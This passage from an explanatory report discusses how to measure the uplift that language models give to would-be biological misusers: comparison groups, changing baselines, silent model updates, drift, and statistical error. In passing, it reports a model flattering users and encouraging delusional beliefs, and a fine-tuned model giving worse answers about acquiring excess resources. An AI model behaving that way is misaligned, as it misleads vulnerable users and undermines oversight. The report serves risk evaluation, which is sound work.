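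Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times, in a harness with extra tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model. The difference means little with so few runs, but the result resembles what Zhang and colleagues found with novices. In both cases, people using a model did not clearly do better than a model working alone.

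The version of the model can also matter, as two studies from 2024 show. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, which compared biologists with students, used a research-only version with weaker safeguards. RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), used public versions to test how well 36 people, from novices to experts, could plan an attack with or without a language model. Plans scored slightly lower with one model than with the internet alone and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants had trouble getting past the models' refusals.

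The two results are therefore answers to different questions, and RAND's weak result might reflect effective safeguards, weak models or both. Refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle for Zhang and colleagues' novices about a year later. The researchers found no sign of difficulty with safeguards in the comments of 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models. However, participants may have had difficulties without mentioning them, and the questions covered general biology as well as its dangerous parts.

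### Does uplift rise or fall with skill?

There are good reasons to expect either experts or novices to gain more from a model. An expert has less to learn from it but can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. A novice has more to learn but may not recognise good advice or be able to follow it. Uplift might therefore be greatest among people with intermediate skill, who can use the help and still need it.

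OpenAI's trial is one of the few that included people of different skill levels. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts' measured gains were larger, but none of the gains was statistically significant, and the difference between two uncertain gains is more uncertain than either gain.

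Anthropic's more recent evidence is mixed on whether a model helps less knowledgeable users more. Several experts who probed Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model's performance on chemical tasks rose with the user's scientific expertise. But in a harmless exercise on protecting rice from disease, two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant specialist. Each team paired one biologist with a partner skilled in using language models.

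Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That would be true if all six teams had been equally good, in which case chance alone would have put two generalist teams in the top two places one time in five. But with only six teams, a real difference in skill could have gone undetected, especially as the partners may have varied. Every team also had the model, so the exercise measured performance with help, not uplift. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar complaint about a later model's evaluations, which relied heavily on human judgement but may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

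Combining separate studies doesn't solve the problem. The odds ratio was 4.16 for Zhang and colleagues' novices, and the ratio between average marks was 1.97 for Anthropic's biologists. These figures don't show that novices gain about twice as much, because the biologists had less room to improve. They started from a mark of about 0.34 out of 1, so even perfect protocols would have given a ratio of only 2.9. The novices started from an accuracy of 5 per cent, which left room for a twentyfold increase. The studies also differed in task, scoring, models and safeguards, any of which could account for the gap between the figures.

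A better design would give novices and experts the same task, with and without the same model, and subtract one uplift from the other:

(p1 − p0 for experts) − (p1 − p0 for novices)

If the novice and expert groups are the same size and their results vary by similar amounts, detecting a difference between their uplifts takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. The task must also be one that some novices can do and some experts fail. Otherwise, one group will have no room to show a change.

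### When the scale decides the answer

Even unlimited data wouldn't settle whether novices or experts gain more, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose two studies of the same task have no sampling error. Study A finds that a model raises novices' success rate from 2 to 8 per cent, and study B finds that it raises experts' success rate from 40 to 60 per cent.

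| | Study A: novices | Study B: experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 2% | 40% |
| Success with the model | 8% | 60% |
| Absolute difference | 6 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Average attempts per success | 50 → 12.5 | 2.5 → 1.7 |

Experts gain more than novices if uplift is measured as the difference between success rates, but less if it is measured as their ratio. Counting failures instead of successes reverses the ranking again, since the model prevents a third of the experts' failures but only about 6 per cent of the novices'. All of these figures are correct, so an evaluator has to choose among them according to the question about harm being asked.

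The number of additional successful attacks depends on the absolute difference and on how many people try. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts each made one attempt, the model would add 1,000 × 0.06 = 60 successes among the novices and 50 × 0.20 = 10 among the experts. The experts have the larger uplift per person, but the novices account for most of the additional harm because there are more of them. With 500 experts instead of 50, the experts would account for more. The calculation treats every success as equally harmful, although an expert might attempt something worse.

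The risk ratio is useful for estimating how an existing risk would change. If a government expects one successful attack by a novice every twenty years, a ratio of 4 means it should expect one every five years, provided that access to the model doesn't change how many novices try.

For someone who will keep trying until they succeed, the number of attempts may be the most useful scale. If attempts are independent and the chance of success stays the same, a novice needs an average of 1/0.02 = 50 attempts without the model and 1/0.08 = 12.5 with it. An expert saves less than one attempt on average. The saving matters most when each attempt is expensive or risks discovery, since a misuser who could never have made 50 attempts might manage 12.

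In real data, which of two tests shows more uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' scores from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems with viruses, and from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent on their questions about human pathogens. The rise on the pathogen questions was larger in percentage points (30.9 against 22.6) but smaller as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4). Zhang and colleagues single out the fourfold rise on the pathogen questions as their most extreme case, although the virology scores rose more than fivefold.

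A few answers can change the ratios a lot because their denominators are small. The study used 60 virology questions, and if novices answered each about once without a model, their 5.1 per cent score is roughly three right answers. Two more right answers would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3 and removed the reversal, while the difference would have fallen only from about 23 points to 19.

### Choosing the comparison group

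The comparison group raises a similar problem, because it determines what the figure measures. Two more invented groups can be added to the earlier example, in which 45 per cent of beginners succeed with a new model, 30 per cent with an old one and 10 per cent with web search.

| Comparison group | Its success rate | Uplift of the new model | Question that the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 10% | 35 points | How much does this model add to what people could do without any AI? |
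| Internet with AI summaries | 15% | 30 points | How much does it add to an ordinary web search today? |
| Developer's older model | 30% | 15 points | What changes when the developer replaces one model with the next? |
| Freely downloadable model | 35% | 10 points | What does it add to something that nobody can withdraw? |

All four uplifts describe the same model and the same beginners. Anthropic's trials include a real example of the first and third rows. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 20 molecular biologists with doctorates to spend up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows. People with a model scored about twice as high as people with only the internet, but Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. The first result is relevant to deciding whether to allow such models at all, and the second to deciding whether to replace Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, though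 a modest difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

Another choice is whether people get the new model in addition to what the comparison group has, or instead of it. In a trial that compares a model with the internet, participants given the model normally keep the internet too. In a trial that compares it with an older model, the new model replaces the old one. This matters most when the older model is downloadable, because its users can remove its safeguards. Suppose a new model refuses most requests, and 12 per cent of beginners succeed with it, compared with 35 per cent using the downloadable model. A trial that replaced the downloadable model with the new one would measure an uplift of −23 percentage points. But a misuser who can choose between them would use the downloadable one, so the new model's uplift would be about zero.

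Some evaluations ask experts to imagine a comparison group, which is cheaper than recruiting one but replaces a measured p0 with an opinion. The experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic rated its uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. The median was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, one level below help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. After the rice exercise, graders estimated that the work the teams had finished in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That suggests an enormous saving, but no team actually did the work without AI, and people often misjudge how long unfamiliar projects take.

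### A baseline that moves

If the fair comparison is with the most accessible alternative, as Anthropic holds, the right comparison group changes over time. When web search was the obvious way to look things up, a group with only internet access represented what a person would have done without the model. For many people the obvious alternative is now another chatbot, and even an ordinary search can include a language model's output unless researchers turn off AI summaries. Anthropic's own products have also changed the alternative. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed its Fable models, which have safeguards, to make capabilities like those of Mythos more widely available.

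If evaluators keep updating the comparison group to match what people currently have, they measure only what each release adds. Small additions can then accumulate without anyone noticing. Suppose the success rate starts at 10 per cent, each new model adds 4 points to the best existing one, and a developer must strengthen its safeguards if a release adds more than 10 points. After ten releases the success rate is 50 per cent, but no release has triggered the requirement. Anthropic warns of a similar "frog-boiling effect" when evaluators judge scores on a biology test mainly against those of earlier models.

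A fixed comparison group avoids this. Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when language models were much weaker, so its reference point does not rise with each release. But the figure then includes everything that has changed since 2023, so a model can show a large uplift even if ten rivals offer the same help. A regulator concerned with the total danger from AI would still want this figure, but a developer would learn little from it about whether withholding its own model would make anyone safer.

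The tools of 2023 are also hard to recreate. An internet-only group in 2026 searches a web that contains newer papers, newer tutorials and text written by language models. Its members may also have learned some of what they know from a chatbot before the trial. Blocking AI tools during the trial doesn't remove either influence, so p0 may rise even if the written rules for the comparison group stay the same. The group with the model also benefits from the better web, so uplift could rise or fall. To find out which, researchers would have to keep the model and the task fixed and recruit new people for both groups.

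## What happens to an estimate when the model is updated?

Keeping the model fixed is hard because a provider can change a service such as ChatGPT or Claude without changing its name. Each service consists of trained parameters (the weights), standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools, software that chooses which model answers, and the servers that run it all. A change to any of these can alter p1, and an outside evaluator may see no sign of it.

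### What can change under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a test that asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

The June version of GPT-4 classed nearly every number as composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so this would score about 50 per cent regardless of the model's ability, and the fall doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, but the June version usually gave a one-word answer. As a result, the instruction added 24.4 points to the March version's accuracy and almost nothing to the June version's. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction lowered the March version's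 accuracy by 0.9 points and raised the June version's by 15.8. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt will add as much to one version's score as it added to another's.

OpenAI offered those two versions under dated names, so Chen and colleagues knew which one they were testing. A developer can switch other names to a new version at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the model behind one such name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", in conversations with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. In August 2025, bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, outweighed good behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, the good outweighed the bad by a similar margin. The August data came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in procedure might explain part of the reversal, but GPT-4o behaved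 about the same both times, which makes that less likely. The comparison covers only 14 conversation openings and did not measure misuse.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests when it began on 5 August 2025, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Active Site's trial was still running when the fault began. The fault was then too rare to have had much effect on the result, but Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

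In 2026 the problem was in Claude Code, a product built around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the product's default reasoning effort in March, and a bug later that month made it discard its earlier reasoning. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and one evaluation then showed a 3 per cent drop. None of this affected the API, which other programs use to send requests to the model. An evaluator testing through the API would have seen no change, although people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

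| What changes | What an outside evaluator can see |
|---|---|
| Weights | A new version name, if the provider issues one |
| System prompt | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
| Safeguards | More or fewer refusals, but often not their cause |
| Tools and default settings | New tools and announced settings, but not hidden faults |
| Routing between models | Very little |
| Servers and the software on them | Nothing, unless the answers change noticeably |
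| Retirement of a version | The retirement itself, perhaps too late to repeat an old test |

Routing is especially difficult for evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that nobody outside the company can test this automatically at scale.

Evaluators can look for hidden changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for over four months at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. It tracked the probabilities of individual tokens (words or parts of words) and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of the providers it contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details, but Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

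For the many services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two or more next words are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model alters their relative likelihood. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. An evaluator can use either method to detect that something has changed, but not to determine whether uplift has changed, since an update that alters the choice between two almost equally likely words may not affect anyone's success.

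### When the model changes during a trial

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed for RAND worried about such changes. The team found researchers through a review of published uplift studies and asked them to suggest others. It approached 53 people, and 16 agreed to interviews, which took place in July and August 2025. Fourteen worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company. RAND first released the study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in a series that doesn't always go through peer review. Interviews like these can identify problems, but they can't show how common they are, especially when the interviewees recommended one another.

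The team sorted the practitioners' concerns into nine challenges. The only one it rated as native to language models was that the model can change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. One practitioner, discussing a cybersecurity study, had begun to see many more refusals from "the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a change that reaches all participants and one that reaches only some of them. Suppose the teacher with the weather stations runs her trial on two Saturdays, each with 50 beginners who have the chatbot and 50 who don't. Between the two days, the provider updates the chatbot for everyone. Of the beginners with the chatbot, 20 per cent succeed on the first Saturday and 40 per cent on the second. Of those without it, 10 per cent succeed on both days. Across both days, the success rates are 30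 per cent with the chatbot and 10 per cent without it, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. This is a valid estimate of the effect of having the chatbot, as it changed, over those two days. If the teacher knows about the update, she can also report an uplift of 10 points for the old version and 30 for the new one, because both groups took part on both days.

Suppose the provider updates only paid accounts, and the teacher has given paid accounts to the adults and free ones to the teenagers. With the chatbot, 40 per cent of the adults and 20 per cent of the teenagers succeed. Without it, 10 per cent of each group do. She would conclude that the chatbot helps adults three times as much, although the whole difference may come from the update. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot doesn't rule this out, because the version they get still depends on their age group.

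The overall figure of 20 points would still be valid for that mixture of versions, as it was when some beginners could send photographs. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven changes could prevent a study from identifying cause and effect at all. The risk is greatest when comparing kinds of users or two models, because a change on one side looks like a real difference between them.

Anthropic's misrouting fault gave some people much worse service than others under the same model name, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Even an update that reaches everyone on the same date can affect participants unevenly if they start at different times, because early starters will have done more of their work with the old version. Researchers can keep the main comparison fair by recruiting both groups at the same rate.

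### Drift and error

Drift is a change in the quantity itself, whereas error is the difference between a measurement and the quantity's value when it was measured. A steel bar's length drifts if the bar lengthens as the workshop warms up, while an engineer who misreads the scale makes an error.

The next table gives invented results for a chatbot whose provider updates it in March and adds a stricter filter in May. Each month, a new group of 200 beginners tries the task, 100 with the chatbot and 100 without it.

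| Month | Version | Success with chatbot | Success without | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| February | A | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| March | B | 38% | 10% | 28 |
| April | B | 37% | 11% | 26 |
| May | B with stricter filter | 13% | 10% | 3 |
| June | B with stricter filter | 16% | 11% | 5 |

Each month's uplift has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2-point differences within each version could easily be due to chance. The jump of 22 points from February to March is about three times its standard error of 7 points, so it is probably drift.

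If a researcher who didn't know about the updates pooled all six months, the success rates would be 22.2 and 10.2 per cent and the uplift 12 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 16. The versions averaged 5, 27 and 4 points, so none had an uplift near 12. More participants would narrow the interval around 12 without bringing it closer to any version. If the threshold were 15 points, the pooled estimate would fall below it, and the researcher would miss the two months in which uplift was far above it. The estimate does correctly describe the six months as a whole, in which the chatbot added 72 successes among 600 people.

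Researchers need to know how much their results vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by asking an unchanged model the same questions twice. In a typical case, the share of acceptable answers differed by about 3 percentage points. Readings of an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

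Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance test, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. By this rule, trials with people can reliably detect only large drifts. If the teacher's first trial, with 100 people per group, gave an uplift of 20 points, its standard error would be about 5.5 points. The difference between two such trials has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the smallest detectable drift is about 22 points. If uplift doubled from 20 to 40 points, a second trial would still fail to show a significant change about three times in ten.

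Test conditions can also affect whether drift shows up. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about matters such as acquiring more resources than a task needs. Its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on good advice when the model reasoned before answering, and 30.4 points lower when it didn't. The study used two small models, caused the drift deliberately and measured how the models tended to behave rather than what they could do. Still, it shows that a retest in one setting can miss a large change in another, so retesting U at one point doesn't show that the rest of the function has stayed the same.

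### How long an estimate stays useful

An out-of-date estimate can still support a decision if it was far enough from the threshold. Suppose a trial finds that uplift is at most 9 points, and a developer must strengthen its safeguards if uplift reaches 15 points. If updates, better harnesses and more skilful users could together add at most 1 point a month, the developer can rely on the result for six months. If they could add up to 3 points a month, it can rely on the result for two months.

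Measuring that rate would take a series of comparable trials. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said this is often unrealistic, because researchers can't rerun a trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, but have to recruit new people each time. One interviewee added that even the same group would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to language models.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated a harmless trial with software developers. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers the second result unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want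 to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. A misuse trial could have similar trouble finding ordinary people who will work without AI for eight weeks.

For these reasons, retesting an old snapshot doesn't recover its old uplift. Suppose the teacher kept a snapshot of her chatbot and tests it two years later alongside the newest version, with new beginners.

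| Trial | Success with chatbot | Success without | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, first trial | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Old version, two years later | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| New version, two years later | 60% | 25% | 35 |

The old version's uplift has fallen from 20 to 15 points although the snapshot is identical. The new beginners are better at using chatbots, but they also do better without one. The retest is still useful, because it lets her divide the change since the first trial into two parts:

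35 − 20 = (35 − 15) + (15 − 20) = 20 − 5

The new version added 20 points, and changes in people and the web took away 5. Without the snapshot, she would have seen only the rise from 20 to 35 and might have concluded that the new version added 15.

### Snapshots, regular trials and benchmarks

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, to give identifiers to the whole configuration as well as the model, and to let researchers use snapshots in secure environments. The configuration needs an identifier because a model's behavior can change even when its weights don't, as Anthropic's server faults show. Researchers could also send a fixed set of test prompts throughout a trial and record the date of any change in the responses. They need the provider's cooperation to guarantee a fixed version, unless the model is freely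 downloadable and they can store and run it themselves. A snapshot keeps the model from changing during a trial, but it doesn't make the result apply to the next model.

In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes dealing with new models by running a thorough trial about twice a year, and more often later, and using the results to check the benchmark tests that developers run on every model in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. It would not work for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, or where a few months of added risk would be intolerable.

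Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, because a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. He points out that adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited the participants. But to get a separate figure for each model, they would have to randomly assign participants to different models, which requires more participants.

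Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and at that pace most models would never have a trial of their own. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people as new models appear. This would give more up-to-date results if researchers also kept recruiting people without the models and compared only those who took part at the same time.

Between trials, estimating a new model's uplift depends on whether researchers can use benchmark scores to extend an earlier model's trial result to it. Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark and a trial finds an uplift of 5 points. A later model scores 80. If uplift is proportional to the score, the later model's uplift is about 7 points. If uplift is zero up to a score of 55 and then rises by one point for each point of score, the later model's uplift is 25 points. Both rules fit the single trial. To choose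 between them, researchers would need trials of several models with the same task and similar participants, and preferably predictions recorded beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks can help. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A task that every model passes, or every model fails, can't show which model is better. The study found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguished between models, but some still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Righetti adds that benchmark scores in different fields often rise together, so a score may reflect abilities beyond those tested. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that 2026 models avoid mistakes that misled Active Site's novices also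 supports this view.

Studies that included people provide the evidence against relying on benchmarks. Active Site's trial found no benefit on its primary outcome despite the models' high benchmark scores, and Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored below the models they were using. Agreement between benchmarks doesn't explain this gap, because none of them measures whether a person can use the answer. Benchmarks are therefore better at showing when a new trial is due than at predicting its result. A large gain on the difficult tasks is a good reason to run the next trial sooner. The absence of a gain is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since people may have learned to use the models better.

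## What do error, repeatability and reproducibility mean for uplift?

A team that repeats a test on an unchanged model will seldom get exactly the same number twice. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same team repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when the team, the equipment or some other stated condition changes. A test can have excellent repeatability but poor reproducibility, and then a margin of error based only on one team's repeated runs will be too small for comparisons between teams.

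### Random error, systematic error and the definition

The teacher with the weather stations measured an uplift of 20 percentage points. Suppose she repeats her trial with new beginners and gets 14 points, then 23. Chance affects which beginners she recruits, which group they join and who breaks a part, and the error this causes is called random error. It varies unpredictably between repetitions, and averaging over many repetitions removes most of it.

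Systematic error stays the same or changes predictably across repeated measurements. If some people in the group without the chatbot always use one secretly on their phones, the measured uplift might be 4 points too low in every trial. Averaging a hundred trials would then give a very precise estimate that is still 4 points too low. To remove the error, the teacher has to find out about the phones and collect them.

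Definitional uncertainty is neither kind of error. The uplift ranged from 5 to 35 points depending on the tip sheet, and the definition didn't specify a sheet, so neither 5 nor 35 was an error.

For any one set-up, the measured result is

result = U + b + e

where U is the uplift in that set-up, b the systematic error and e the random error. If e has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent repetitions has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so more repetitions shrink the random part. They leave b as it was. They also provide no information about U in the set-ups that the teacher didn't try.

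### The standard error of an uplift

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over many repetitions of the study. For two separate groups of n1 and n0 people, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 )

The two terms are the variances (squared standard errors) of the two rates. The variances add because the groups are independent. For the teacher's 100 people per group, SE = √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100), or about 5.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 to 31 points. She would need four times as many people to halve its width.

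These formulas are old, but developers often published test scores without any error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply them to language models, and gave particular attention to a common mistake. The simple formula assumes that each result is independent of the others. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's corrected standard error is

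SE(clustered) = √( SE² + S/n² )

where S takes every pair of different results from the same cluster, multiplies their distances from the overall average, and adds up the products, counting each pair in both orders. If members of a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

The correction roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model on a reading test called DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, and raised it by only a tenth on another reading test.

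When all clusters have m members and the correlation between members of the same cluster is r, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the teacher seats her beginners at tables of five and assigns whole tables to the chatbot or to web search. Neighbours copy one another, which produces a correlation of 0.25. The variance doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), so with the same number of people the standard error rises from 5.5 to 7.7 points and the interval for her uplift now runs from about 5 to 35 points.

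The same thing happens when each participant answers many questions. Ten people who answer 40 questions each produce 400 answers. If the correlation between one person's answers is only 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the 400 answers give about as much information as 82 independent ones. Each extra question per person helps less than the one before, because the study still has only ten people.

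### Splitting the variance

Standard errors of this kind describe one study. Researchers estimate how far its result might differ from another team's by splitting the variance into components, one for each source of variation. Suppose many laboratories test the same snapshot of a model on the same tasks, and the model's success rate varies for three independent reasons.

| Source of variation | Variance (squared percentage points) | Standard deviation (points) |
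|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 36 | 6 |
| Prompt | 16 | 4 |
| Run | 4 | 2 |

Two runs by one laboratory with one prompt differ only because of the run component, so the repeatability standard deviation is √4 = 2 points. Results from different laboratories with different prompts vary because of all three components, so their variance is 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 and the reproducibility standard deviation is √56, or about 7.5 points.

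Researchers can recover the components by letting one more thing vary at a time. Repeated runs in the same laboratory with the same prompt have a variance of about 4. Single runs with different prompts in the same laboratory have a variance of about 20, and subtracting 4 leaves 16 for the prompt. Single runs from different laboratories, each with its own prompt, have a variance of about 56, and subtracting 20 leaves 36 for the laboratory. A team working alone can estimate the repeated-run and prompt components but has no data on the laboratory component.

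The components also show which kind of repetition is worth doing, because averaging divides each component by the number of laboratories, prompts or runs in the average.

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one prompt, one run | 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 | 7.5 |
| One laboratory, one prompt, 100 runs | 36 + 16 + 4/100 = 52.04 | 7.2 |
| One laboratory, ten prompts, ten runs of each | 36 + 16/10 + 4/100 = 37.64 | 6.1 |
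| Four laboratories, each with its own prompt and one run | 56/4 = 14 | 3.7 |

Four runs in four laboratories are far more informative than 100 runs in one. The 100 runs also give a misleading margin of error if the laboratory calculates it from them alone. It would report a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 points and a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.4. If the deviations follow a bell curve, that interval would contain the average over all laboratories and prompts only about 4 per cent of the time. The interval from a single run, plus or minus 3.9 points, would contain it about 40 per cent of the time.

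Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Language models acting as judges scored the answers again. With 100 comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one prompt covered the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably well. With 2,000 comparisons, they covered it only 78 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent. In two other applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones.

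The largest component of the variance differs from test to test. When three language models judged whether answers were safe, differences between the judges made up 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average, and the wording of the judges' prompt made up less than 0.5 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2 per cent. An evaluator therefore can't reuse the components estimated in a published study, and Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate them.

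Changing the harness can also remove apparent differences between models. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, gives intervals based on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The order of two models whose intervals overlap could easily change in another harness, though overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good.

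The size of a component depends on which conditions the researcher includes. Messing tried five prompts on MMLU and excluded one because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until they were cut off. With the other four, the prompt-related components made up 2.7 per cent of the variance. If he had kept the fifth and marked the unfinished replies as wrong, those components would have made up 70 per cent. Excluding the fifth prompt is sensible in a test of knowledge, but it might belong in a study that estimates what careless users get from a model.

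### The questions asked and the questions that might be asked

A similar choice determines whether differences between questions count as error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions, so it is related to the universe score.

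The two usually have similar estimates but different margins of error. For n questions answered K times each, Miller's variance for the average is

(V + W/K)/n

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between its answers to one question. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 100 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 5 points. Ten answers to each reduce it to 3.2, and endless repetition reduces it only to 2.9, because V/n remains. Someone who cares only about those 100 questions can drop V, since the questions are no longer a sample of anything. The standard error is then 1.3 points with ten answers per question and approaches zero with more.

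For this reason, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A misuser won't ask the questions in the test, so a study of uplift usually needs generalized accuracy, with its wider margin of error.

Keller and colleagues estimated the components for 22 language models on three benchmarks, using generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that gives each question its own difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which the models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about tables of data, the models' results on any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about formal logic, difficulty varied less between questions and results on the same question varied more. Adding new questions would therefore improve the estimate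 more for the table problems than for the logic problems, where repeated answers to the same questions would also help.

### When an error cancels

Uplift is a difference between two groups, so an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. If a strict examiner lowers the success rate by 6 points both with and without the chatbot, the uplift doesn't change. The more similar a laboratory's effects on the two groups are, the more of the laboratory component cancels out.

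Suppose laboratories vary by 36 squared points in the success rate with the model and by another 36 in the rate without it, and r is the correlation between the two effects. Their contribution to the variance of uplift is

36 + 36 − 2r × 36 = 72(1 − r)

The prompt component of 16 remains in full because only the group with the model has prompts. Each group also has its own run component of 4, and together these add 8.

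| Correlation between a laboratory's two effects | Variance of uplift | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 16 + 8 = 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 36 + 16 + 8 = 60 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 72 + 16 + 8 = 96 | 9.8 |

Uplift can therefore be more or less reproducible than the success rates behind it, which had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Errors in the two groups' success rates are plausibly highly correlated when they come from faulty materials, a short deadline or a strict examiner, provided both groups work in the same place at the same time. Errors that affect only one group don't cancel. Refusals, the harness and training in how to use the model change only p1, while secret use of a chatbot by the comparison group changes only p0. A grader who likes fluent prose may also favour one group.

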